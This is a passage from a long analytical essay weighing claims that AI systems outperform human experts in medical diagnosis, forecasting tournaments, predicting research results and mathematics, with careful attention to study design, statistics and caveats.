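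| Model | Alone | With the panel |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 78.6% | 81.9% |
| GPT-5 | 78.9% | about 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72% | almost 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | almost 69% |

GPT-5 alone led the physicians by 42.8 points, about nine tenths of MAI-DxO's 47.1-point lead. The panel made no noticeable difference to accuracy on the emergency cases, where GPT-5.5 scored about 85% with or without it. The panel helped the weakest model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the most, but that model still did worse with the panel than GPT-5 did without it.

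GPT-5.5, the newer model, scored lower than GPT-5 on the journal cases when it worked alone. With the panel, it scored higher. A model's result evidently depends a good deal on how the testers tell it to investigate, so a low score with a short prompt may understate what the model can do.

The panel also saves money. In the preprint, o3 alone spent an estimated $7,850 per case, mostly on tests, while the physicians spent $2,963. A version of MAI-DxO with a budget scored 79.9% and spent $2,396. Accuracy tended to rise with spending, but ordering too few tests can't be the main reason the physicians scored lower, because this version spent less than they did.

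### The physicians' conditions

Nori and colleagues recruited 21 physicians with a median of 12 years' experience, 17 in primary care and four hospital generalists. The physicians tried to solve the 56 most recent cases and averaged 19.9% accuracy. They weren't allowed to use search engines, medical websites or language models, because a search could have turned up the published case.

This rule removed much of what a working doctor relies on. Mediafax's *Microsoft a dezvoltat un AI care pune diagnostice pas cu pas* reports that physicians in the *Science* study scored 36% with textbooks and online resources and about 22% without them. If the physicians in the two conditions were equally good, the references raised scores by about 14 points, which is a large gain. Physicians with references still scored 47 points below MAI-DxO.

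More time might also have helped the physicians in the preprint, who spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each case. They had no time limit, but each worked through an average of 36 cases, which took about seven hours, and some may have hurried. A doctor with a puzzling patient on the ward can read about the case at home and ask a colleague the next morning.

### What the simulation makes easier

The models may have seen the published cases in training, though the evidence suggests that this had little effect. Most of the 56 recent cases appeared after the training data of the models in the preprint ended, and those models did at least as well on them as on the older cases. This check may not work for GPT-5.5, which came out in April 2026, after the journal published every case in the set. But GPT-5.5's modest score without the panel doesn't look like the result of memorised answers.

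The gatekeeper's invented findings are a more serious problem. The preprint includes a full transcript for a 63-year-old woman with breathlessness and swelling. The system first suspected IgG4-related disease, an immune disorder, and ordered the blood test for it. The record had no result, so the gatekeeper made up a normal one. The system then moved Erdheim-Chester disease, a rare build-up of immune cells in the tissues, to the top of its list and ordered a biopsy, leg X-rays and a gene test. The gatekeeper also made up the biopsy and X-ray results, and both showed typical signs of Erdheim-Chester disease, the correct diagnosis.

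The gene test in the record also pointed to that disease, so the system might have reached the diagnosis without the invented findings. But results in a hospital are often less clear. Suppose a biopsy misses a disease in 30% of the patients who have it. A gatekeeper that has the answer may return the textbook finding every time, in which case nobody who orders the right biopsy gets a false negative. The physicians had the same gatekeeper, but such consistently clear results give a larger advantage to whichever side thinks of the right disease more often.

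Nori and colleagues asked physicians to review 508 of the gatekeeper's replies. The physicians flagged eight as possibly inappropriate and decided that none gave away the diagnosis. This is good evidence that the replies didn't hint at the diagnosis, but weaker evidence that the test results in them were as messy as real ones, because a perfectly typical biopsy result looks appropriate when a reviewer reads it on its own.

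All the patients in the journal cases also had illnesses notable enough to publish. Nori and colleagues point out that they couldn't measure false positives, meaning diagnoses of diseases that people don't have. A system that suspects rare diseases too readily could do very well on the journal cases but raise many false alarms in a clinic. In an invented example, five of 1,000 people who visit a clinic have a rare disease. A system detects it in four of them, but also wrongly suspects it in 5% of the other 995, which is about 50 people. Only 4 of its 54 warnings are right, and the other 50 people may face scans, biopsies and weeks of worry.

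The emergency cases are closer to everyday medicine, but they also have weaknesses. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* describes 488 records of patients admitted to hospital from an emergency department, 325 of which the researchers used for the published scores. The collection excludes patients who went home the same day or straight to intensive care. Clinicians reviewed 71 of the records and corrected the reference diagnosis in 13 (18%). If the unreviewed records contain errors at a similar rate, even a perfect diagnostician would be marked wrong on many cases, and the scores of 80.3% and 46.8% are less exact than they look.

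### Real records from a Boston emergency department

In a study led from Harvard, Brodeur and colleagues tested o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024, on the records of 76 real patients at a Boston hospital. The model and the physicians it was compared with gave diagnoses at three points: when a nurse first assessed the patient's urgency (triage), when the patient first saw a doctor, and at admission to a ward or intensive care. Each time, the model received only what the hospital's electronic record contained at that moment. ČT24's *AI předčila lidské lékaře, diagnózu v praxi určila mnohem lépe, ukázal výzkum* reports that the researchers did not tidy up the data, so the model had to cope with the abbreviations and shorthand that doctors use.

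Two other doctors judged the answers without knowing whether a person or the model had written them. According to NDTV, they found that the model matched or beat the physicians at every stage and did especially well at triage, when the least information was available. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that the model's triage diagnosis was right or very close in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for the physicians.

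These percentages correspond to about 51 and 42 patients, a difference of only nine. If the two sets of answers were independent, the standard error of the 12-point gap would be

√(0.67 × 0.33 / 76 + 0.55 × 0.45 / 76) ≈ 0.08

or 8 points. The true figure is probably somewhat smaller, because the model and the physicians diagnosed the same patients, but the lead at triage could still owe a lot to luck. The human side was also tiny, with two physicians, and a result against two people says little about the best emergency doctors.

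The study is still valuable because its cases were not selected for publication in a journal and no second model supplied the patients' findings. The gap between the model and the physicians was much smaller than in Microsoft's simulations. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell why, but it may be that o1-preview is an older model, that the physicians were diagnosing the kind of patients they see every day, or that a model trained on a wide range of text has more of an advantage with unusual diseases.

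Brodeur and colleagues also tested the model on other tasks, including famously difficult cases from Massachusetts General Hospital and decisions about antibiotics and end-of-life conversations. On those treatment decisions, it did significantly better than people using ordinary tools such as Google Search. The title of their 2024 preprint began with "Superhuman performance", but the title in *Science*, as M3 Global Research lists it, begins with "Performance". The fact-checker SAFE went through a similar change.

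### AMIE and its patients

In both studies, the models worked from text that clinicians had already written. But a large part of diagnosis is getting information from patients, who forget things, describe pain vaguely and leave out whatever embarrasses them. Google and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston tested this part with AMIE, a medical conversation system built on a language model, and published the results in *The Lancet* in October 2026.

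Between April and November 2025, 98 adults with a new, non-emergency complaint chatted with AMIE in writing up to five days before seeing their doctor. A physician watched each conversation live and could stop it. No physician had to, according to TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings*, though they noted one invented statement by AMIE and had to clarify clinical points in five conversations.

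The absence of any emergency stop is reassuring but does not rule out a fairly high rate of dangerous conversations. If one conversation in 33 needed a stop, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in 98:

(1 − 1/33)^98 ≈ 0.05

Libnanews' *AMIE* reports that the doctors' eventual diagnosis was first on AMIE's list in 56% of cases, in the top three in 75%, and in the top seven in 90%. Digital Trends' *A clinical study with Google’s special chatbot shows a strong future* gives the 90% figure for the whole list, which is easy to mistake for a rate of correct diagnoses. The 56% is the figure most comparable to MAI-DxO's 83%. The lower number doesn't make AMIE the worse system, because it had no test results, physical examination or complete medical record. Much of a high score in the simulations may depend on having any test available on request.

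NDTV's *Google AI Medical Assistant Shows Doctor-Level Diagnostic Reasoning* reported in March, when the preprint appeared, that raters who didn't know which suggestions came from AMIE judged its diagnostic reasoning comparable to that of primary care physicians. The physicians' treatment plans were more practical and cost-effective. Both comparisons were uneven because the doctors could examine the patient, which favoured them, and had read AMIE's conversation before 44 of the visits, which may have shaped some of their reasoning. In 25 of those cases, they thought it might have changed their approach.

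The patients were a fairly easy group. They spoke English, already belonged to the clinic and could use its website, and the researchers excluded people with known pregnancies or psychiatric complaints. The study shows that AMIE could take a useful history under supervision, but provides no evidence that it diagnoses better than an ordinary family doctor.

### Settling on an answer too early

Another 2026 study seems to contradict the high scores. Researchers at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, and elsewhere gave 21 models 29 standard cases in stages, starting with age, sex and symptoms. According to Xinhua's *Why can't AI serve as qualified doctors despite high test scores?* (2026), every model failed more than 80% of the time to produce an appropriate differential diagnosis, the list of diseases that could explain the findings so far. Doctors use this list to decide what to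 rule out.

The two kinds of result are compatible, because naming the disease a patient turns out to have is a different task from listing everything a careful doctor should consider. Suppose a patient has chest pain that is probably muscular. A model that answers "muscle strain" will usually be right, but a doctor who doesn't also consider a heart attack will eventually send home a patient who then dies of one. A score based only on the final diagnosis gives no extra credit for ruling out the dangerous possibility. However, medical students graded the models' lists, and the failure rate alone doesn't show how practising doctors would have done on the same cases.

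The researchers found that models tend to settle on one diagnosis too soon when several remain possible. Nori and colleagues saw the same fault in o3, which stuck with its first impressions when it worked without the panel. Doctors also make this mistake, which they call premature closure. The panel's gains suggest that better instructions can partly correct it in a model.

AMIE's invented statement is a more typical failure of language models. A doctor can also misremember a symptom, but a model can fluently state a detail that has no basis in the conversation, and a doctor reading its summary may have no reason to doubt it. A correct suggestion can also do some harm. One clinician worried that AMIE had frightened a patient by mentioning lymphoma, a cancer, as a possibility.

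Diagnostic accuracy scores don't measure these harms. To measure them, researchers would have to randomly assign patients to care with or without a model and then compare their health. Neither Microsoft's simulations nor the two Boston hospital studies did this. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026), a summary for clinicians, recommends treating models as a source of second opinions until there is more evidence from trials in ordinary care. This advice is sensible because a second opinion can help even if the model is no better than the doctor, as long as the two make different mistakes.

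### The missing specialists

On difficult written cases, language models are clearly better than generalists, including good ones. The best of the 21 physicians in the preprint scored 41%, while o3 alone scored 78.6%. That physician's score, based on about 36 cases, has a standard error of roughly 8 points, so bad luck can't explain the difference.

But a generalist isn't the best doctor for such a case. A family doctor who suspects an unusual cancer refers the patient to a cancer specialist, and Microsoft didn't test specialists or hospital teams. Nori and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that medicine is too large for one doctor to realistically master the full range of cases. They describe the models as combining a generalist's range with a specialist's depth. The scores support the claim about range, but the claim about depth needs a comparison with specialists in each field.

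The journal cases could not show a model outperforming the hospital teams who originally solved them, because the published diagnoses were treated as the correct answers, as the labellers' answers were in the study of Reddit users. The teams also had days or weeks to work on each case, and could examine the patient and consult one another. A fairer test would use cases that no one could solve until a later autopsy or a new gene test revealed the answer, since a model could then do better than the specialists.

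However, comparing a model with the right specialist for each case would be somewhat unfair to the model. Patients with an unexplained illness don't know which specialist they need, and some see several before anyone finds the cause. The fairest comparison is with a hospital's whole referral process, including its delays and mistakes. A model might do very well in that comparison because it can consider every specialty at once.

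Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, called the *Science* results a step towards "medical superintelligence". They demonstrate that AI can outperform generalists on written cases when findings are supplied on request. This is a weaker sense of "superhuman" than beating the best people, but it matters commercially and medically because many patients wait months for a specialist or never see one.

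Microsoft and Beth Israel Deaconess plan to test MAI-DxO in the hospital. Patients who agree will use it alongside their normal care, and researchers will compare its recommendations with the doctors' decisions. Normal care there includes consultations with specialists, so the study could provide the comparison that the simulations lacked.

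## Forecasting events and the results of experiments

A model can't have memorised the answers to a forecasting test, as it might have in the medical studies, because the answers don't exist yet. People also valued forecasting long before computers existed, and have paid astrologers, insurers and intelligence analysts for it.

It is also fairly clear who the best human forecasters are. Psychologists who ran large forecasting tournaments called the people who consistently did best "superforecasters". Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues in which superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could tell events that would happen from those that wouldn't as reliably as regular forecasters could at 60 days.

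### The Brier score

Forecasters usually answer with a probability, and the most common way to grade it is the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (forecast probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose someone gives three events probabilities of 90%, 70% and 20%, and only the first two happen. The squared errors are 0.01, 0.09 and 0.04, which average to a Brier score of about 0.047. Somebody who always answers 50% scores 0.25. A forecast of 90% for something that doesn't happen has a squared error of 0.81.

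If an event really has a chance q of happening and the forecaster says p, then

expected score = (p − q)² + q × (1 − q)

The first part is zero when p equals q, so forecasters do best by stating what they believe. Skill cannot remove the second part, which is 0.25 for a coin toss and about 0.01 for an event with a 1% chance. A mediocre forecaster with easy questions can therefore get a better score than an excellent one with hard questions, which matters when people and models have answered different questions.

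### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, runs ForecastBench, a continuing test with two kinds of question. Software generates the dataset questions from sources such as share prices and economic statistics. The market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, where the current price or average forecast reflects what many people already expect. If a contract that pays a dollar when an event happens costs 36 cents, the price implies a chance of about 36%.

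In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several language models, and has another model weigh their reasoning. On market questions, it was the first AI system to rank above the median superforecaster forecast. The institute described its results as more consistent with parity than with AI systems being ahead.

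The superforecasters' answers used in the comparison all date from 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares a continually improving system with human forecasts from a single point in time. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the institute lists the same weakness among its own caveats and planned a new round for autumn 2026.

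Because the two sides answered different questions, the institute has to adjust for difficulty. On market questions, it subtracts the market's own squared error:

adjusted score = forecaster's Brier score − market's Brier score

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), by a pseudonymous analyst, recalculates these scores from the public data. It finds that 39 superforecasters had a combined Brier score of 0.0830 on the 57 market questions with known answers, while the market scored 0.1003. The superforecasters' adjusted score is therefore −0.0173. Cassi's is −0.0220, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.040 to −0.006. The superforecasters' score is well inside that interval, so Cassi's lead is very weak evidence that it forecasts market questions better than they do.

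### What the human forecasts contribute

Everyone who answered a market question on ForecastBench, person or machine, could see a recent market price. A forecaster with no insight at all could simply have copied it. Dominus worked out what copying would have earned on the Brier Index, the scale that ForecastBench now publishes:

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100

Always answering 50% gives an index of 50, and perfect foresight gives 100. The figures below are for market questions in August 2026, adjusted for difficulty.

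| Forecaster | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who copied the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters (2024) | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

Without the human forecast, the ordinary models were hardly more accurate than answering 50% to every question, and even when given it, they were less accurate than the human forecast itself. Of 527 sets of forecasts, 442 were significantly worse than the market price. After Dominus corrected for the number of comparisons, none was significantly better, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

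Dominus's analysis has had no formal review, but he published the code, and his central point follows from the scoring rule. Cassi and the superforecasters both saw a price, so the contest between them is fair in this respect. But it compares how much each can add to a forecast that other people have already made, so it doesn't show that a model could replace the crowd.

Dataset questions have no such price, and language models are doing better on them. In July, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters in the preliminary results for these questions. The institute acknowledges that the task suits language models, because it mostly requires looking up data and calculating how often similar events have happened. For questions about share prices, a statistician with forecasting software would be a better comparison than a superforecaster who is good at politics.

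A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* objected that it compared a single model with the median forecast of a group of superforecasters. A group's median is usually more accurate than most of its members, as the podcast listeners' most common guess was. A system that matches the median's accuracy is therefore probably better than a typical superforecaster, though it may be worse than the best one.

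### Bots against professionals

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a stricter comparison. Developers enter bots, which are programs that use one or more language models to research a question and estimate a probability. Ten professional forecasters with strong records answer some of the same questions. In spring 2026, both groups answered 99 of the same questions, on subjects from Tesla's deliveries to elections. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts so that no bot could copy them.

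Metaculus combines the professionals' forecasts into one and does the same for ten bots. It picks these bots by their results on other questions, which prevents it from selecting the ones that happened to be lucky on the shared set. On a yes-or-no question, the score is

score = 100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened / professionals' probability for it)

A score of zero is a draw, and a negative score means the professionals won. If the professionals gave an 80% probability to an event that happened and the bots gave it 60%, the bots' score is about −29. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the average scores for six seasons.

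| Season | Bots' average score |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did, for example 65% instead of 80%. By summer 2026 the difference had shrunk to less than 1% and could easily have been due to chance.

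The professionals have still come out ahead every season, and the data don't establish that the bots are their equals. The confidence interval for the spring result runs from −4.9 to 2.4, so it is compatible with either a modest human lead or a small bot lead. The professionals did better on 64% of the spring questions, but the average was close because the bots tended to win by larger margins.

Individual scores favour people more than team scores do. In spring, nine of the ten professionals scored higher than every bot. In summer, four did, although Wilson counts 274 bots, and among so many a few should have done very well by luck. The teams still nearly drew, possibly because bots make more varied mistakes and so gain more from being combined, but nobody has shown that this is the reason. A team of all 274 bots, most of them weaker, scored −12.1.

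*AI forecasting in 2026*, a review from earlier in the year, also compares the bots with weaker forecasters, and puts them above the general public and close to the combined forecast of Metaculus's ordinary users. The trend since then has favoured the bots. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would overtake the professionals by mid-2027. That no longer looks far-fetched, but as of December 2026 nobody has shown that AI has overtaken them.

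### The Metaculus Cup

However, an AI bot beat people to win the Metaculus Cup, a four-month tournament with hundreds of entrants, on 5 September 2026. Other AIs came second and fifth. The Hindustan Times names the winning bot's developer as Jeffrey Liang of Texas, who estimates that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. He beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

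The victory is less informative than the headline because of how the Cup awards points. A forecaster earns them for being close to the truth for as long as possible, which rewards people who revise their forecasts the moment news arrives. Suppose a question is open for 100 days, and an announcement on day 40 makes the answer 95% certain. Two forecasters both say 50% before the announcement and 95% after they hear of it. The bot hears at once, and the person notices a week later. Using Brier scores for simplicity, and assuming the event happens,

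bot: (40 × 0.25 + 60 × 0.0025) / 100 ≈ 0.102

person: (47 × 0.25 + 53 × 0.0025) / 100 ≈ 0.119

The bot scores about 15% better with the same judgment. This hardly matters on a single question, but Metaculus adds about four questions a week, or roughly 70 a season, and few people with jobs check all of them every morning.

Answering many questions also helps a forecaster rank highly. In the spring 2026 Cup, a simple bot built by Metaculus came 33rd out of 1,130, inside the top 3%. *AI forecasting in 2026* also ranks it among only the 54 entrants who answered more than three quarters of the questions, and there it was 33rd again, in the bottom half. All 32 entrants who beat it had therefore answered more than three quarters of the questions, while most of the 1,097 below it had answered fewer.

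Liang's bot presumably answered most of the questions too, since it would otherwise have been very hard to win, but the *Hindustan Times* report doesn't give the number or specify whether the bot used human forecasts. It could have, because Metaculus shows entrants what other users predict, and its instructions for a 2025 Cup advised them to "Check the comments and community forecasts for additional insights". A bot that starts from the crowd's forecast and adjusts it for recent news could do very well without much independent judgment.

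There is some evidence that constant attention doesn't fully explain the success of Liang's bot. When it won the Cup, it was also leading a competition that Metaculus runs only for AIs. Metaculus (2026) doesn't require entrants in its normal bot tournaments to update their forecasts, so constant attention should help less there. But neither result shows that the bot can beat the best people, because one competition is only for AIs and many top human forecasters don't enter the Cup. *Tetlock Among the Machines*, a blog post by a forecaster who works with one of the start-ups, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches.

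The same post, Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), explains the bots' strength well, arguing that people often substitute judgment for research they don't have time to do. For one Cup question, a bot read election results in Amharic in documents from Ethiopia's electoral board. For another, it monitored Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. The author thinks a model does in half an hour what would take him a week. As with the AI's long messages in the persuasion experiment, this advantage is real but comes mainly from working faster.

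The professionals' contest ended in a near-draw. It scores each forecast at a single moment, which limits the benefit of constant updating. A bot won the Cup, which rewards constant updating. This is what one would expect if the best bots judge about as well as the best people but update their forecasts more persistently.

### Profits on prediction markets

Some developers cite trading profits as evidence of forecasting ability. A developer at the start-up Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, according to the Hindustan Times. That is almost 16 doublings, which someone staking everything on one fair coin toss after another would achieve about once in 60,000 attempts. Luck alone would therefore be a poor explanation if the trader had been chosen in advance, but it is much more plausible if the trader became known because of the winnings.

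Trading profits also depend on speed as well as accuracy. A program that reads an announcement two seconds before everyone else can buy at the old price without predicting anything. Another start-up, FutureSearch, had earned about 6% on $100,000 since June. Both results show that bots can find mispriced contracts, but they don't measure how a bot's forecasts compare with those of a named person who had the same information at the same time.

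### Thirty ventures

Researchers at the University of Michigan had language models, 346 managers and three investors predict how 30 crowdfunded ventures would rank in success, a kind of forecast that investors are paid to make. They scored the predictions by rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted order is perfect and 0 if it is unrelated to the real one. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.74, while human scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.45.

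Thirty ventures are few, however many people rank them. A standard approximation converts a correlation r to a scale on which its error depends only on the number of items, n:

z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

standard error of z ≈ 1 / √(n − 3) = 1 / √27 ≈ 0.19

On the transformed scale, Gemini's 0.74 becomes 0.95. Going two standard errors either way and converting back gives a range of roughly 0.5 to 0.87. The best human result, 0.45, has a range of about 0.1 to 0.7, so the two ranges overlap. If their errors were independent, the gap would be about 1.7 standard errors, which is suggestive but short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The true uncertainty could be smaller, because both sides ranked the same ventures. But Gemini was the best of several models, and the best of a group has usually had some luck, which makes the gap less convincing.

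The gap between Gemini and the weakest human results is much too large to be due to chance. The tournament is good evidence that a model can rank such ventures better than many managers. But three investors are too few to represent the profession, and investors normally meet the founders before deciding which company to back. A repeat with 200 ventures and 50 successful investors would reduce the standard error to about 0.07 and show whether Gemini's lead extends to them.

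### Which result did the experiment have?

Scientists predict results whenever they choose an experiment, and a reliable prediction could save them a year of work. The best-known test of such predictions is BrainBench, from *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024). Each item contains the original abstract of a neuroscience paper and a coherent version with a changed result. The task is to pick the original.

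The researchers measured each model's perplexity on both versions and counted the less surprising version as its choice. The test therefore uses next-token prediction directly, without asking the model a question. The models were right 81.4% of the time on average, compared with 63.4% for 171 neuroscience experts and 50% for guessing.

That is a large lead over suitable people on something they care about. But the papers were already published, so they might have been in the models' training data. Luo and colleagues checked for memorisation by comparing the models' perplexity on the text with how far an ordinary compression program could shrink it. A model that has memorised a passage predicts it much better than its compressibility would suggest. They found no signs of this, so memorisation is unlikely to explain the whole lead, although a model can also learn a finding from a press release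 or a later paper without memorising the summary.

The altered versions are a bigger concern. Changing "increased" to "decreased" may leave a sentence that fits slightly less well with the next one, and perplexity is very sensitive to such mismatches. Some of the 18-point lead could therefore come from detecting edits. The experts also chose between two finished summaries, whereas a scientist planning an experiment has neither. BrainBench shows that models recognise plausible findings better than the experts did, which is an easier task than predicting a result before anyone has written it up.

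*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 on 70 survey experiments, with 476 measured effects, run on representative samples of Americans. GPT-4 simulated how people would respond, and its predictions correlated at 0.85 with the real effects. The correlation was 0.90 for unpublished studies, which GPT-4 could not have read.

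Of the three kinds of research prediction, this one has the cleanest check for leakage, and GPT-4 passed it. The comparison with people is less impressive, because GPT-4 matched or beat the human forecasters but had no clear lead over the best of them. A high correlation also doesn't show that the predicted effects are the right size. If every predicted effect were three times too large, the correlation would be the same, but a charity relying on the predictions would badly overestimate what its campaign could achieve.

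*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) compares how well language models and human experts predict which of two AI research ideas will do better on a set of standard tests. On ideas about language processing, a version of GPT-4.1 that had extra training on earlier results and could search for papers was right 64.4% of the time. Human experts were right 48.9% of the time, no better than chance.

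These percentages match 29 and 22 correct answers out of 45. On a test of that size, the standard error of the gap would be about 10 points, so a 15-point lead is only moderately strong evidence. The researchers also tested the system on unpublished ideas, where no results could have leaked, and it got 63.6% right. The system has probably learned something about predicting results, but experts who do no better than chance are a weak comparison group, however well they know the field.

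### Is it one ability?

OpenAI's o3 provides the best evidence that success at forecasting prices, elections and experiments doesn't come from a single general ability to weigh incomplete information. A simple bot built on o3 came second among all the bots in Metaculus's tournament for April to June 2025, according to Metaculus. But Wen and colleagues found that o3 did no better than chance at choosing between machine-learning ideas, even with the same search tool as their own system. Their system's extra training on earlier results made the difference, which suggests that success at this task depends on knowledge of the field.

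Models have a similar weakness on conditional questions, such as how a certain party's victory would change the chance of a stock-market crash. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes a test, about a year earlier, in which models did significantly worse on such questions than on ordinary ones. In late 2026, experts at the Forecasting Research Institute thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions. These questions often matter most, because a government considering a policy needs to know what would happen with and without it.

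Even for ordinary questions about events, there is little evidence of breadth. The spring comparison with professionals covered 17 categories, from space to cryptocurrencies, but had only 99 questions, or about six per category. The bots did better than the professionals on numerical questions and worse on yes-or-no and multiple-choice ones, but these samples were also small. Hardly any of the questions were about events more than a few months away. A forecaster at the start-up Mantic told the *Hindustan Times* reporter that he thinks people are still better at forecasting years ahead, but good AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to check.

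Models have beaten ordinary forecasters and some experts at several kinds of prediction, with a different system and method in each case. They have roughly matched the best human forecasters on questions about the next few months.

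## Mathematics and programming

A computer can check a mathematical proof or test a program as soon as it is written, whereas a forecast can't be scored until the outcome is known. The check works even if no person could have produced the proof or the program. A proof checker can therefore confirm that a model is right even where experts are wrong. Models got little credit for this in the studies of peer review and diagnosis, because people supplied either the judgments or the reference answers.

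Automatic checking also makes rare successes useful, because software can throw away thousands of failed attempts and keep the one proof that works. Developers use such checks as rewards in reinforcement learning, which is another reason to expect models to do especially well in mathematics and programming.

### How a computer checks a proof

Mathematicians wanted such checks before language models could write proofs. In 1998, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no way of stacking equal spheres is denser than the one greengrocers use for oranges. After four years, twelve referees would say only that they were 99% certain the proof was correct, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber*. Hales then started a project to check the proof by computer, which lasted from 2003 to 2014.

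Most of the recent checks use Lean, a programming language that began at Microsoft. An author writes a theorem and its proof as code. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, the author writes them as 2m and 2n and derives 2m + 2n = 2(m + n). Lean expands this into elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel rejects the proof unless every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. The kernel contains no language model, so fluent writing can't affect the result.

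The kernel can still have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) demonstrates one, now fixed, that made Lean accept a bogus proof of that theorem. Programmers have therefore written other versions of the kernel in several languages. A bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains.

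Even a perfect kernel confirms only that the code proves the statement written in it. If someone accidentally writes an easier statement than intended, Lean will accept a proof of it. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, has published four questions to ask about any proof "verified in Lean": whether the statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a flaw in Lean.

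Checking the code also doesn't confirm that the accompanying paper is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof of a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof incorrectly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0. When they told the model to turn this argument into Lean code, it used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the code, so the check did not reveal the error in the written proof.

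### Contests and problems with known answers

AI developers claimed perfect scores for their systems at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. Seven of the 666 contestants also had perfect scores. The Olympiad has six problems worth seven points each, so a system that scores all 42 points can only tie with those seven, even if it is more capable. The contestants are also still at school. The result puts AI level with the world's best school students at short problems, which is impressive but can't show an ability beyond the best people.

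Epoch AI's FrontierMath is a collection of much harder problems with answers that a computer can check. On its hardest part, Tier 4, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. Epoch AI had to correct the set before this, because automatic checking is reliable only if the answer key is right. Somebody had already solved each problem, so on any one problem Astra couldn't do better than the mathematician who wrote it. But these mathematicians work in different fields, and probably none of them could solve nearly all the others' problems. Astra's score is therefore strong evidence of wide coverage, like the score of the model that beat ten specialists on a test of ten fields, but it doesn't show that Astra is better than each specialist in their own field.

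Open problems don't have this limit, because nobody has solved them. FrontierMath Erdős contains 68 of them, and AI solved two within the test's fixed budget. That is only 3%, but people had solved none of them. The comparison is somewhat unfair to people, because many experts have tried and failed to solve some open problems, while others have received hardly any attention.

### Famous problems

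AI developers made several much larger claims in autumn 2026. The table gives their status in early December.

| Claim | Announced | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: a smoothly flowing fluid can reach infinite speed (Navier–Stokes) | 8 September | Lean proof published; mathematicians think it is correct |
| OpenAI: 722 manuscripts on open problems | 6 October | About 42% of the main results have Lean proofs; OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts |
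| OpenAI: Yang–Mills theory exists | 26 October | Lean proof published; five outside physicists accept it |
| Levent Alpöge and Claude: the Riemann hypothesis | 20 November | Outside experts have certified the Lean proof; no decision on the prize |

Three of the four concern Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid's velocity u changes:

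∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f, with ∇ · u = 0

The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid. On the right, p is the pressure, f is any outside force, and ν is the viscosity, which evens out differences in speed. The second equation means the fluid can't be compressed. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts smoothly could reach infinite speed in a finite time, at which point the equations would stop working.

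OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that an unreleased system had proved that this can happen. Its example is a vortex that spirals towards a point under a smooth outside force. According to Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?*, about 10,000 copies of the model worked on the problem at once. They reached a solution after 88 hours, and the Lean version took another 17.

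Bastounis and colleagues found that the Lean code doesn't match the accompanying paper. The paper claims a bound that depends on four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean theorem needs five and is therefore weaker. Elsewhere, the code reaches a different bound by a different argument. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen nevertheless thinks the code contains a genuine solution, and that OpenAI thinks its models may have found two separate proofs. The theorem is therefore well supported, but mathematicians still have to check the paper in the usual way.

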